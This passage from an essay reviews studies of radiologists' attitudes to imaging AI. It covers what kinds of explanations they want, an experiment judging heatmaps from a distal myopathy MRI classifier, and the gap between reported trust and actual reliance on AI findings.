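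Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists in the Netherlands and Switzerland for *From resistance to reliance* (2026) and found more interest in speed than in explanations. All 18 named time as a factor in whether they would use an AI tool, 17 named accuracy, and nine mentioned transparency. Most of them did not want full technical details, and several compared what they needed to their working knowledge of a CT or MRI scanner, which is enough to notice when something has gone wrong. For a heatmap, such knowledge would include how the software makes it, which public product descriptions often leave out.

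Half of the 18 wanted AI to draw their attention to important details, for example by marking abnormalities. Three said they would tolerate some false alarms if they could verify them quickly.

In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024) surveyed 47 breast radiologists in Sweden in late 2021 and found demand for more information about the AI and for explanations of its results. The researchers also warn that explanations can lead to over-reliance, and that nobody has settled what kind of critical check radiologists are supposed to carry out.

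### Seven radiologists and five maps

Survey respondents who ask for an explanation may imagine a heatmap that outlines the disease. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) showed radiologists real heatmaps from a network they had trained to recognise distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases, on MRI. The network classified about 95% of images correctly in cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data for testing.

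Seven radiologists with one to nine years of experience outlined the disease on five images and then judged the network's maps of the same images. They complained that the colour was too broad and generic, lay outside the relevant muscles, and left out parts of them. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. In a few comments, though, they called individual maps "fairly useful", and one map helped to tell healthy muscle from diseased.

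Asked about trust at the end, five said they distrusted the model and the other two said they tended to distrust it.

Measurements support radiologists' complaints about the maps. On four of the five images, between 6% and 33% of the colour lay inside the region a senior radiologist had outlined. On the fifth, 80% did. The maps also described the model poorly. On average, the network's confidence fell by almost the same amount whether the researchers first blurred the most highlighted parts of the images or the least highlighted parts.

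Whether a heatmap is off target also depends on which radiologist drew the outline. On the image where 80% of the colour fell inside the senior radiologist's outline, two of the seven had outlined regions that contained 2% of the colour or none.

The distrust of the model is harder to justify, since most of its answers were correct, at least on images like those in the collection. The maps may have caused the distrust, but the experiment can't establish that, because the researchers asked about trust only once, after the radiologists had seen the maps, and had no group that saw the network's answers alone. The question was also ambiguous. The researchers meant it to cover trust in the network's explanations, but the answer options were about trusting "the model".

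These results are consistent with the surveys, because clinicians can reasonably want a visual explanation and still reject the ones they get. A hospital should therefore not treat the demand for explanations as evidence that its radiologists will find a particular heatmap helpful.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is also a poor measure of how much a radiologist relies on AI. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 US radiologists who read head CT scans remotely with software that overlays suspected bleeding on the image. Of these, 33 said they trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

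If the radiologists behaved exactly as they answered, the overlay would almost never correct a mistake and could only make them more confident in what they already thought. They had reasons to be sceptical, since only 12 found false alarms rare enough to be acceptable and 22 said that the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits. In free comments, some asked for more precise localization.

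But people can rely on software without noticing any conflict. Only four of the 65 said that they looked less thoroughly at a scan when the AI reported no bleeding. In the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, experienced readers found far fewer of the unmarked cancers with AI than without it. The survey respondents and these readers worked with different kinds of images, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, people can report in a survey only the influence they are aware of, and the physicians in the ChestAId experiment did not notice the effect that boxes had on them. Del Gaizo and colleagues likewise treat the survey answer as a perception, not a measurement of behaviour.

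Radiologists can also follow an AI finding they don't trust. In the same survey, 21 of 65 respondents felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI. This fits a study by Bernstein and colleagues, in which radiologists accepted more false alarms when the AI's result would stay in the patient's file.

Some questions about trust require respondents to imagine a situation. Just over half of the Swedish breast radiologists said they would trust AI assessments to a high or somewhat high degree, but Högberg and colleagues let them decide what "trust" meant. Seven of the 18 radiologists whom Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed raised concerns about over-reliance. They usually described it as something that might happen once AI became very accurate, but in the experiments it happened with AI that was often wrong.

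Asking radiologists how often they change their readings may not show how much they rely on the AI. The Korean radiologists rated their trust in the software at 66.5% on average, and said that they changed their own reading about 16% of the time after consulting it. Suppose one radiologist disagrees with the AI on 16 films out of 100 and always changes the reading to match, while another disagrees on 32 and does so for half of them. Both would answer 16%, although only the second ever overrules the software. To tell them apart, a hospital would have to record each radiologist's reading before showing the AI's result. It would also need to find out what the patients had to learn whether the radiologists were right to change their readings.
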